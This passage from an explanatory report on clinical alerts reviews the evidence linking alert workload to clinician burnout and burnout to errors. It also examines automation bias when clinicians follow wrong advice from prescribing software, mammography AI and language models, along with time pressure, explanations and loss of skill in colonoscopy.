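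Burnout rates also vary by profession and specialty. *Changes in Electronic Notification Volume and Primary Care Provider Burnout* (2023) reports burnout in about half of US primary care physicians and up to a third of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Nurse practitioners diagnose and prescribe, so their rate may not apply to nurses on hospital wards. *Electronic Health Record Alert-Related Workload as a Predictor of Burnout* (Gregory, Russo and Singh, 2017) cites a meta-analysis in which primary care physicians had significantly higher burnout scores than specialists.

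Many of the doctors counted in a burnout rate of 42% have a mild or early form, and nobody knows how severe burnout must be before it affects their work with software. The rate therefore doesn't show how many doctors are too exhausted or detached to read a warning.

### Do alerts cause burnout?

Most research on this question concerns inbox messages, which clinicians and researchers often call alerts. These messages wait in a list until the clinician opens them. They may contain a test result, a refill request or a patient's question, and they often create work, such as calling the patient. A decision-support alert usually appears in response to something the clinician is doing and may need only a click.

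Inbox messages also take much more time than decision-support alerts. Primary care clinicians in the study by Gregory and colleagues estimated that they spent an average of 2.3 hours a day on inbox messages. At Duke, the median total dwell time for interruptive inpatient alerts was 49 seconds a month, although this excludes drug-interaction alerts. Even convincing evidence that inbox messages cause burnout would not show that decision-support alerts do.

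Gregory and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 16 clinicians at a large Veterans Affairs hospital in the southern United States. It measured perceived workload with five statements, such as "The number of alerts exceeds what I can effectively manage." The clinicians also estimated how many hours they spent on messages each day. The researchers called these estimates objective workload, but they did not count the messages.

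Perceived workload predicted two of the three parts of burnout on the questionnaire Gregory and colleagues used, physical fatigue and cognitive weariness. It did not clearly predict emotional exhaustion, the only one of the three that shares its name with a part of the Maslach inventory. Reported hours predicted none of the three. Gregory and colleagues concluded that perceived burden, rather than time spent, predicts burnout.

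Sixteen people are too few to support the second half of that conclusion. The correlation between hours and physical fatigue was 0.44, but with a sample this small the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. The first half is also uncertain, because clinicians who are already exhausted may be more likely to agree that their messages are unmanageable, however many they receive. In group discussions, some participants said their main difficulty was the lack of protected time to deal with messages, and others didn't want fewer messages because they feared missing something.

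*Are specific elements of electronic health record use associated with clinician burnout* (Hilliard, Haskell and Gardner, 2020) had better data on workload. It matched a Rhode Island survey of burnout with computer logs for 422 clinicians at the outpatient sites of two health systems. The odds of burnout were 3.81 times as high among clinicians with the most patient call messages as among those with the fewest (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 10.14). If 30% of the low-volume group were burnt out, that ratio would imply a rate of 62% in the high-volume group, with an interval of 38% to 81%.

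Jercich's *Clinician burnout correlates with volume of EHR patient call messages* reports that these messages include questions from patients, refill requests, forms and other tasks, nearly all of them unpaid. Burnout had no significant association with the other workload measures, which included appointments per day, time spent reviewing charts, orders, test-result messages and the length of notes. *Association of physician burnout with perceived EHR work stress* also links burnout to messages asking a physician to authorise a prescription. These findings suggest that the work a message creates matters more for burnout than the message's arrival on the screen.

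Baxter and colleagues examined 1.45 million messages that the San Diego physicians had received in the year before the survey and found no clear association between burnout and message volume. Physicians with burnout had received an average of 2,501 messages and the others 2,270, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Negative messages don't seem to explain burnout either, since they made up about 5% of the total in both groups.

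But the San Diego result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The confidence interval runs from 272 fewer messages for physicians with burnout than for their colleagues to 735 more, or almost a third more. The study also mixed radiologists, anaesthetists and other hospital doctors with outpatient doctors, for whom the inbox may be a much larger part of the work. Hilliard and colleagues studied only outpatient sites, where an effect of messages would be easier to find.

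A programme at the Veterans Health Administration, the US government's health system for military veterans, provides a stronger test because the number of messages changed. In 2017 the agency told its facilities to standardise which inbox notifications were mandatory and to train primary care staff to switch off others they didn't need. *Changes in Electronic Notification Volume and Primary Care Provider Burnout* compares burnout at 138 facilities before and after the programme, using survey answers from 6,459 primary care clinicians. Average daily notifications per clinician fell from 128 to 114.

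Changes varied widely around the average, with notifications falling by more than 30% at 20 facilities and rising by more than 30% at seven. The researchers compared each facility with itself over time to remove the effect of stable differences between facilities, such as location or the kinds of patients they served. They found no significant association between burnout and an increase or decrease of any size in notifications.

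Burnout fell even at facilities where the number of notifications hardly changed, from 51.1% in 2016 to 43.8% in 2018. It fell further, from 61.3% to 46.3%, at the seven facilities with the largest increases in notifications. More notifications probably didn't help those clinicians. Their burnout had been unusually high to begin with, and extreme figures tend to move back towards the average. Someone who looked only at facilities with fewer notifications could have credited the programme with a large success.

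The result is good evidence that cutting the number of notifications is not enough to reduce burnout greatly, but weaker evidence that notifications have no effect on it. The programme removed many low-value notifications that clinicians may already have been ignoring, so it may have saved them little work. Facilities also chose many of the changes themselves, and the surveys couldn't follow individual clinicians.

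Other working conditions seem to matter more than the software. Kroth, Morioka-Douglas and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Electronic Health Record Design and Use Factors With Clinician Stress*, surveyed 282 clinicians. Together, nine factors in the design and use of the record system accounted for 6.8% of the variation in burnout. Adding conditions such as a chaotic workplace and control over workload raised this to 36.2%. These percentages don't measure causes, because a clinician's control over workload may depend on the software. But they make it unlikely that alerts alone, which are one part of the record system, are a main cause of burnout.

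There is very little evidence on whether decision-support alerts themselves cause burnout. Jankovic and Chen (2020), in *Clinical Decision Support and Implications for the Clinician Burnout Crisis*, reviewed 89 articles from 2018 and 2019 and concluded that decision support can contribute to frustration and burnout. Only nine of the studies used a tool to measure burnout, stress or satisfaction after clinicians used the software. Most of the others measured things like how relevant clinicians found the alerts or how often they accepted them. There is a strong case that decision support frustrates clinicians, but it is mostly an assumption that this frustration leads to burnout.

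*The Impact of Digital Hospitals on Patient and Clinician Experience* offers a little more support. It describes a study of 12,004 nurses at 343 hospitals, in which poorer usability of the whole record system was associated with 1.41 times the odds of burnout. Alerts affect usability, but so do slow screens and repeated data entry. Exhaustion could also have led the nurses to rate the software lower.

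### Does burnout cause errors?

The best-known estimate comes from a meta-analysis that is no longer considered reliable evidence. *Association Between Physician Burnout and Patient Safety, Professionalism, and Patient Satisfaction* (Panagioti, Geraghty and Johnson, 2018) reported an odds ratio of 1.96 for patient safety incidents among physicians with burnout. It included 47 studies and 42,473 physicians, according to Healio's coverage at publication (Healio, 2018).

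The journal first published a correction, *Errors in Data Entry and Figures* (2019). A University of Manchester panel then investigated and found no evidence of intentional fabrication, but it thought that flaws in the review process had probably caused further errors, and it could not confirm that the results were wholly valid. The journal's editors retracted the paper in May 2020 with a *Notice of Retraction* by Bauchner and Redberg (2020), so the figure of 1.96 should no longer count as evidence. The journal sometimes replaces a retracted paper with a corrected version, but it did not do so here, according to Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal retracts well-publicized paper linking doctor burnout to patient safety* (2020).

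The newer meta-analysis by Hodkinson and colleagues reaches nearly the same number. Panagioti is its senior author, and several others from the original team took part. It is a larger review with its own search, covering 170 studies of 239,246 physicians, rather than a corrected edition of the retracted paper. The researchers asked each study's authors to check the data taken from it. Those who replied, from 84 studies, confirmed the data as accurate in 96% of cases.

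Thirty-five of the studies, with 41,059 physicians, examined the association between burnout and safety incidents. The pooled odds ratio was 2.04 (95% confidence interval 1.69 to 2.45). Describing this as double the risk exaggerates the difference when incidents are common. For example, if 20% of physicians without burnout report an incident, an odds ratio of 2.04 means that 34% of those with burnout do, which is 1.7 times the risk.

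The association was strongest for depersonalisation, at 2.44, compared with 2.15 for emotional exhaustion and 1.47 for reduced accomplishment. This matters for alerts because a detached clinician may be less inclined to investigate a warning. But results differed widely between studies (I² was 87%), and most of the review's comparisons showed signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find a link to be published more often than those that don't.

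A more basic problem is that physicians reported the incidents themselves in 31 of the 39 studies that covered incidents. The same person therefore supplies both the burnout score and the error count, often in the same questionnaire. Someone who feels ineffective at work, which is part of the definition of burnout, may remember more mistakes, judge them more harshly or blame themselves for errors that had several causes.

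A difference in how often physicians report their errors could produce the whole association between burnout and self-reported error. Suppose 20% of physicians make an error in a given period, whether or not they are burnt out. If those with burnout report 90% of these errors and the others report 50%, the rates in the survey will be 18% and 10%. The odds ratio is then about 2.0, even though burnout had no effect on care. These reporting rates are invented, but nobody has measured the real ones well enough to rule out a similar difference.

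Hospital records have weaknesses too. Many errors never reach an incident-reporting system, because a clinician has to notice the error and take the time to report it. *Healthcare Staff Wellbeing, Burnout, and Patient Safety* describes a survey of US nurses in which those with more burnout reported near misses less often and gave their units lower safety grades. If burnt-out staff make twice as many errors but report half as large a share of them, the system will record the same number of errors for them as for other staff.

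Reviewing patients' charts avoids both problems, provided the reviewers don't know the clinicians' burnout scores. *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care*, a review of earlier reviews, includes two that found a link between burnout and errors perceived by clinicians, but no link with errors found in chart audits. Another review found the evidence on safety events inconclusive, while four linked burnout to more of these events.

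For years, some studies have found no link between burnout and errors. Of the 30 studies in *Healthcare Staff Wellbeing, Burnout, and Patient Safety*, 21 linked burnout to significantly more errors, four found the link only for some measures or groups, and five found none. One of the four mixed studies found that among German surgeons, burnout was associated with more diagnostic and treatment errors in men but not in women. Only one of the five studies that found no link used a full set of Maslach questions, so poor measurement of burnout may explain some of those results.

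The most informative of the negative studies, *Temporal Associations Between EHR-Derived Workload, Burnout, and Errors* by Lou, Lew and colleagues, followed 75 interns for six months and measured their burnout, workload and wrong-patient orders every four weeks. The researchers took workload from computer logs and counted an order as a likely wrong-patient error when a doctor cancelled it and soon entered it again for another patient. Interns with heavier workloads had more burnout, but burnout had no statistically significant association with these errors, according to PSNet's summary of the study.

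With only 75 interns, the study could have missed a real effect. The measure also counts only mistakes that a doctor notices and corrects. If burnout makes interns less likely to notice a wrong-patient order, the count could fall while more patients receive the wrong treatment. That would seriously limit the measure's use in research on alerts, where the main concern is whether clinicians notice and correct errors.

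### Which comes first?

Errors can also cause burnout. A doctor who has harmed a patient may feel guilt and dread for months, and Hodkinson and colleagues acknowledge that such events can lead to burnout. Of the 170 studies they reviewed, 150 were cross-sectional, meaning researchers measured burnout and outcomes at the same time. Such studies can't show whether the burnout or the error came first.

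Reverse causation is possible even when a study uses recorded outcomes. *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety* describes a study of 3,052 staff at 74 intensive care units in Switzerland. Higher death rates were associated with more burnout, but the odds ratio was only 1.06 and the lower limit of the confidence interval was just above 1. Length of stay was not associated with burnout. Burnt-out staff may have given worse care, but working on a unit where more patients die could also cause burnout.

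Heavy workload could cause both burnout and errors. The interns' burnout rose and fell with their recent work, and those who moved to lighter rotations recovered, according to Lou's summary of the research. Young doctors, at least, may therefore recover fairly quickly when the work itself changes, although burnout is usually described as building up over months and outlasting a free weekend.

Workload may also lead to errors without burnout. *Secure Messaging Use and Wrong-Patient Ordering Errors Among Inpatient Clinicians* (Lou, Lew and colleagues, 2024) covered 3,239 hospital clinicians across 75,546 workdays. The odds of a wrong-patient order were higher on days with more secure messages, especially for senior physicians. The messages may have interrupted them, or busy days may have brought both more messages and more orders that could go wrong. In either case, a survey taken at the end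 of a heavy month could find burnout and errors together even if neither had caused the other.

Physicians with burnout clearly report more errors. Burnout may well cause some of them, but the records don't yet show how many. The doubling in the meta-analysis is better treated as a measure of association than as an estimate of the harm that treating burnout would prevent.

### Do burnt-out clinicians override more alerts?

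No published study appears to have measured burnout and responses to decision-support alerts in the same clinicians. Ancker and colleagues had years of click data but no burnout scores. Lou and colleagues had repeated burnout scores and computer logs, but they examined wrong-patient orders instead of alerts. The answers in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* concern alert fatigue rather than burnout, with 81% of physicians feeling overwhelmed by the number of alerts and 55% admitting they dismissed them unread.

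Burnout could still plausibly cause inappropriate overrides. Reading an alert and checking it against the patient's chart takes effort, so an exhausted clinician might judge more alerts by their appearance. A detached clinician might read the warning but not care enough to call the pharmacist. Either could increase inappropriate overrides without changing the total override rate much, because clinicians are right to dismiss most alerts.

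A reduced sense of accomplishment, the third part of burnout, could have the opposite effect. Clinicians who have lost confidence in their own work might defer to the software and accept more alerts, including false alarms. If so, the opposite effects could cancel out in a single burnout score, and researchers would need to analyse exhaustion, detachment and reduced accomplishment separately.

If Newton and colleagues are right that dismissing alerts unread protects some doctors from burnout, a one-off survey could easily mislead. Repeated measurements could help distinguish between the main possibilities.

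| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Burnout weakens responses | After a clinician's burnout rises, they act on fewer useful alerts, even at the same workload |
| Workload causes both | Burnout and poor responses rise together, but the link disappears between months with similar workloads |
| Dismissing alerts protects clinicians | Clinicians who start dismissing more alerts have less burnout later |
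| Alerts cause burnout | Burnout falls among clinicians randomly assigned to receive fewer low-value alerts |

A suitable study would survey clinicians every month and link their answers to their alert logs, schedules and patient loads. Reviewers who don't know the burnout scores would judge which alerts were useful, including those the clinicians accepted. The main result would be how the share of useful alerts each clinician acted on changed from month to month. Trainees would be good participants because their rotations change their workload on a fixed timetable. In Lou, Liu and colleagues (2022), *Predicting Physician Burnout using Clinical Activity Logs*, trainees completed monthly burnout surveys and gave researchers access to their record-system logs, so at least collecting those data is feasible.

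Reviewing the alerts would take the most work. The estimate of about 290 useful alerts for detecting a fall from 80% to 70% assumes that responses are independent, but responses from the same clinician resemble each other. In a simple comparison of clinicians with and without burnout, if each clinician contributes ten useful alerts and a tenth of the variation lies between clinicians, each group would need about 550 useful alerts from 55 clinicians. At the Seoul rate of 7% useful alerts, reviewers would have to examine nearly 8,000 alerts per group to find that many.

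A simulation would take less work because researchers could write the cases and know in advance which alerts were correct. They could give every participant the same ten useful warnings among the same false alarms. But clinicians who know that someone is watching may make an effort that they no longer make on the ward, and a simulation has no real patients for them to feel detached from. It could therefore test the effect of exhaustion fairly well but miss the effect of detachment.

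## Accepting advice that is wrong

A clinician who dismisses most alerts can still trust the software too much. They may assume that an order is safe because no alert appeared, or carry out an odd instruction because it is on the screen, as Brooke Levitt did in the 2013 overdose. The two habits can coexist because people learn how far to trust an alert separately from how far to trust the absence of one.

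### Compliance and reliance

Compliance is acting when the software gives a warning, and reliance is not acting when it gives no warning. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, while reliance grows stronger when the system seldom misses a danger.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, only 14% of the alerts were correct, but 99.5% of the patients without an alert were safe. Clinicians who learned from experience would doubt the software's alerts and relax when there were none. Lowering the threshold to be more cautious changes these figures to 8% and 99.7%, which gives clinicians more reason to ignore alerts and slightly more reason to stop checking for themselves when there is no alert.

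The separation isn't complete. Irrelevant alerts made some of Newton's junior doctors suspicious of alerts in general, and a doctor who distrusts the warnings may also distrust the software when it gives none. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises human-factors research, which uses the terms "misuse" for too much dependence on automation and "disuse" for too little. False alarms often cause disuse.

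Automation bias causes two kinds of error. Excessive compliance leads to errors of commission, in which clinicians follow bad advice, for example when a false alarm prompts them to withhold a drug the patient needs. Excessive reliance leads to errors of omission, in which clinicians miss a problem that the software did not flag.

A clinician who makes a mistake while using faulty software might have made it anyway. To measure automation bias, researchers therefore need to know how well people do the same task without software. Several of the best-known experiments lack that comparison.

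### Prescribing with faulty alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient came with a list of drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In three cases, the software warned about the dangerous drug. In another three, it gave no warning about that drug but raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the remaining three, the students had no alerts and knew this. They could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always check.

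| Software | Cases in which students prescribed the dangerous drug | Cases in which students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct alerts | 8% | 5% |
| Faulty alerts | 78% | 64% |

The students made many more prescribing errors with faulty software than with no software. They prescribed the dangerous drug in 78% of cases, compared with 49% without software, and left out the safe drug about nine times as often. Correct alerts prevented most of the errors that students made on their own.

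The students accepted most of the incorrect alerts, but in the same sitting they also overrode correct alerts in 8% of cases, typing reasons such as "patient usual dose". Lyell and colleagues concluded that users have trouble telling when to rely on the software.

The experiment can't show how much harm the missing alert did on its own, because every faulty case also contained a false alarm. A student who had just dealt with that alarm may have thought the case was solved and stopped looking. The 64% is probably too high for working clinicians, because the students hadn't spent months closing irrelevant pop-ups and only seven of them had any training in electronic prescribing. Experienced prescribers override most of the interaction alerts they see, which protects them against false alarms but not against a missing alert.

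Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi later found that when the software was wrong, the students who had checked less made more errors. But checking doesn't always help. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments outside medicine in which people followed wrong advice even though they had opened all the information needed to reject it, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing".

### Mammograms with wrong ratings

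Very experienced specialists also follow wrong suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

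| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were misleading, the most experienced group correctly rated an average of five to six images out of 12, and the least experienced two to three. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was. In practice, that mistake would lead to unnecessary tests rather than a missed cancer.

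These differences overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions. The radiologists never rated images without a suggestion, so the gap of 37 to 60 percentage points combines the help from right suggestions with the damage from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, praises the experiment for comparing each radiologist's ratings with their own but cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. The experiment also counted any rating other than the correct one as wrong, and such an error is often much less serious than overlooking a tumour.

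Errors of omission in mammography can be large. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. At least some of the radiologists seem to have missed the tumour because they didn't search the image properly, rather than because they saw it and deferred to the software.

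That result fits an explanation proposed in 2010 by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, whose alarm experiments are described earlier. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military and concluded that the way people divide their attention can explain over-trust in automation. Because their attention is limited, people move it away from whatever the machine appears to be handling.

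### Do explanations help clinicians reject bad advice?

A common proposal is to have the software explain its conclusion so that clinicians can spot faulty reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They did two cases unaided, then three with predictions from a standard image-reading model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the image the model had used.

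Unaided, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as standard predictions raised it. At those rates, a model that gave no explanations would not improve their accuracy overall if one in five of its predictions were biased in this way.

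The explanations should have made the bias fairly easy to notice because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But they recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, and that difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The experiment therefore shows that these explanations don't solve the problem, though they could still reduce it by a useful amount.

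Explanations also add little when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a highlighted image. The gain from adding the image was not statistically significant.

Written reasoning isn't clearly better than highlighted images. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a language model's answer and then read its step-by-step reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning did not reduce this effect. This result is hard to interpret because it combines answers that stayed the same with answers that got worse, and a physician who keeps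 a correct answer after reading bad advice has done well. The physicians also rated the biased responses much lower, which suggests that many of them noticed something was wrong.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research that helps explain the mixed results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. A highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't meet that condition, because the clinician still has to decide what the patch means. An alert that names the interacting drug and links to its reference page comes closer.

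Explanations may also slow people down, which could be useful. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that users with explanations thought for longer about decisions on which they disagreed with the model. But the extra time helps patients only if it leads to better decisions, and clinicians on a busy shift have little time to spare.

### Wrong advice from language models

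A language model answers almost any question, so clinicians can't learn to treat the lack of an answer as a sign of safety. They can still make errors of omission if the answer leaves out a diagnosis they would otherwise have considered. Errors of commission are easier to test, because researchers can insert a mistake into the answer and see who follows it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About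 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed recommendations also reduced the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

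Only half of the second group's cases contained an error. If those scores average all six cases and the physicians did as well as the first group on the three without errors, they scored about 28 points lower on each flawed case. The training clearly didn't fully protect them from wrong advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, since everyone had taken it. The trial also had no unaided group, so some of the 28 points may come from missing the benefit of good advice rather than from receiving bad advice.

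Wrong advice appears to make clinicians less accurate than they would be working unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined mistakes that a model made by itself. The study's system, CORA, finds relevant passages in guidelines and a textbook, and a language model, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, uses them to write an answer with citations. Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages. They judged whether each passage supported the answer and could then change their own answer.

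Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. In 48 decisions the physician had been right and CORA wrong, and physicians kept the right answer in 31 of them, or 64.6%. Citations made a striking difference:

| The physician's view of the citations for CORA's wrong answer | Right answers kept |
|---|---|
| None supports it | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supports it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

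A citation can look convincing because it concerns the right disease or drug, even if it doesn't show that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the claim look verifiable. The numbers are small, though, and the direction of cause is uncertain. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to change their minds may have read the passages generously.

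The study also shows why "defer less" is poor general advice. The published counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying every answer than the 82.6% they achieved using their own judgement. The physicians rejected correct advice in about a third of the cases where it would have fixed their mistake. A score out of 16 doesn't reflect that some errors on a ward are far more harmful than others.

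Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to help physicians decide when to defer to an LLM. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

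Both groups received the faulty advice, so this preprint measures the effect of the remedy but not the size of the bias. The ratings came from three other language models, which may be better at spotting errors that researchers planted than errors ChatGPT made by itself, because different models can share the same misconception. The physicians received both kinds of cue together, so it is unclear whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything.

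Stronger models have replaced all three of these. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, as the first Pakistani trial was ending, and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Meta followed Llama 4 with Muse Spark in April 2026. In Chanda and colleagues' own benchmark, GPT-5 with the same search system answered 93.0% of questions correctly. Newer models should give clinicians fewer wrong answers to catch. But the Pakistani trials fixed the number of errors in advance, so they measured how physicians respond to errors. A better model doesn't necessarily improve that response, and could worsen it if physicians trust the model more.

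Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of these models have used static text rather than real-time consultations. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or repeat an examination, either of which could expose a wrong suggestion, but may also have much less time to think about the suggestion.

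### How often clinicians catch the error

Clinicians reject a good deal of wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, describes a study from patient care in which a computer had wrongly labelled electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity, as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases and rejected it in the rest. Accepting it led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10% of cases.

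| Task | What the software got wrong | Clinician was right anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Students prescribing (Lyell and colleagues) | No alert for a dangerous drug | 22% |
| Students prescribing (Lyell and colleagues) | False alarm about a safe drug | 36% |
| Radiologists rating mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | Wrong rating | 20% to 46% |
| Physicians answering skin questions (Chanda and colleagues) | Wrong answer, after the physician had chosen the right one | 65% |
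| Clinicians reading heart tracings (*Black Box Warning*) | Wrong rhythm diagnosis | About 75% |

Part of this spread comes from which cases researchers count. Chanda and colleagues counted only physicians who had already found the right answer, while Lyell and colleagues also included students who would have missed the dangerous drug without any software. Students working without software caught it 51% of the time. If faulty software never helped anyone, about 44% of the students who would have caught the drug alone still caught it when the alert was missing, which is closer to the 65% in dermatology.

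The physicians in dermatology also had to commit to an answer before they saw the software's, which may have made them more willing to defend their own. A clinician can check a heart tracing by looking at it, whereas a student who doubts a drug alert has to consult a reference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. No single catch rate therefore applies to clinicians in general.

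### Does a heavy load make clinicians defer more?

In a well-known experiment published in 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people monitor automation worse when they have other tasks to do at the same time. Lyell and colleagues cite it as one source of the common view in human-factors research that automation bias appears only when people are doing several things at once. But they note that some single tasks also produce the bias, perhaps because it is hard to verify that the machine is working correctly.

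Clinicians on a hospital ward have many other tasks, so this finding suggests that they would miss more of the software's errors when they are busy. Clinical experiments so far give only limited support for that prediction.

Lyell and colleagues varied load in two ways. In some cases they interrupted the students with a dose calculation that required them to find and remember three pieces of information. In others they made the case more complicated, with eight drugs instead of three and 17 pieces of clinical information instead of six. Neither change increased automation bias. With faulty software, students prescribed the dangerous drug in 79% of simple cases, 79% of interrupted ones and 75% of complicated ones.

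These results are weaker evidence against an effect of load than they appear. Without software, the students did almost as well on complicated cases as on simple ones, which suggests that the complicated cases weren't much harder. After an interruption, they could see where they had stopped because the half-finished order was still on the screen. They also had only one patient at a time and no pager. Lyell and colleagues accept that more demanding competing tasks on a real ward might have had a different effect.

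Another experiment had a similar result. General practitioners chose drugs for patients in written scenarios, and some changed a correct choice to a wrong one after bad advice, but harder scenarios did not make this more common. Outside medicine, however, people monitoring instruments did worse when they had to remember the danger limits than when the gauges showed them. Memory load may matter more than the amount of information on a page.

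Clinicians complain about time pressure, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested its effect in pathology. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts' estimates crossed a 25% cut-off to the AI's side 67 times. Of these switches, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 were from right to wrong. The switches from right to wrong made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were less accurate under time pressure.

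The 7% is not directly comparable with the higher figures for mammography, because its denominator includes all the assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Calculated the same way, the dermatology study's rate would be about 2%, since physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions. The pathology experiment recorded only 38 switches to wrong advice across its two conditions, so it could have missed a moderate effect of time pressure on their frequency. Its finding about larger errors is also tentative because it rests on descriptive statistics.

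None of these experiments varied how tired the clinicians were. The claim that tired clinicians defer more is inferred from research on multitasking and attention, so it is less well supported than the claim that clinicians in general defer too much. It is plausible, but a tired doctor who wants to save effort might dismiss an alert as readily as accept it. When the software gives no alert, carrying on always takes the least effort, so tiredness should cause harm most consistently through errors of omission.

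To test the effect of tiredness, researchers could give clinicians the same mixture of right and wrong advice at the beginning and end of a night shift, and include cases with no advice at both times. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether tired clinicians were deferring more to the advice or diagnosing worse.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on software for years may lose some of the skill needed to notice its mistakes. This loss of skill would differ from automation bias because it would also affect work done without the software, and telling clinicians to pay more attention would not fix it.

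The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible polyps on the screen during the procedure. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and other researchers published an observational study of Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before the system was introduced with those done without it afterwards. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of patients in the later group. One interpretation is that doctors who had become used to the markings searched less carefully without them.

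This kind of comparison can't establish that the doctors lost skill. The patients differed between the two periods, and any difference in their age or reasons for having the procedure could change how many had adenomas. Staffing and workload can also change over the same months. If the doctors were doing more procedures, tiredness or haste could have lowered detection regardless of the AI. Experienced doctors also seem unlikely to lose a practised skill quickly, so a change in attention is at least as plausible as a loss of ability. Attention might recover after a few days without the software, while a lost skill would need retraining.

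A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for a long period and then test all of them without it on the same recorded examinations. Repeating the test several weeks later would help distinguish habit from lost ability.

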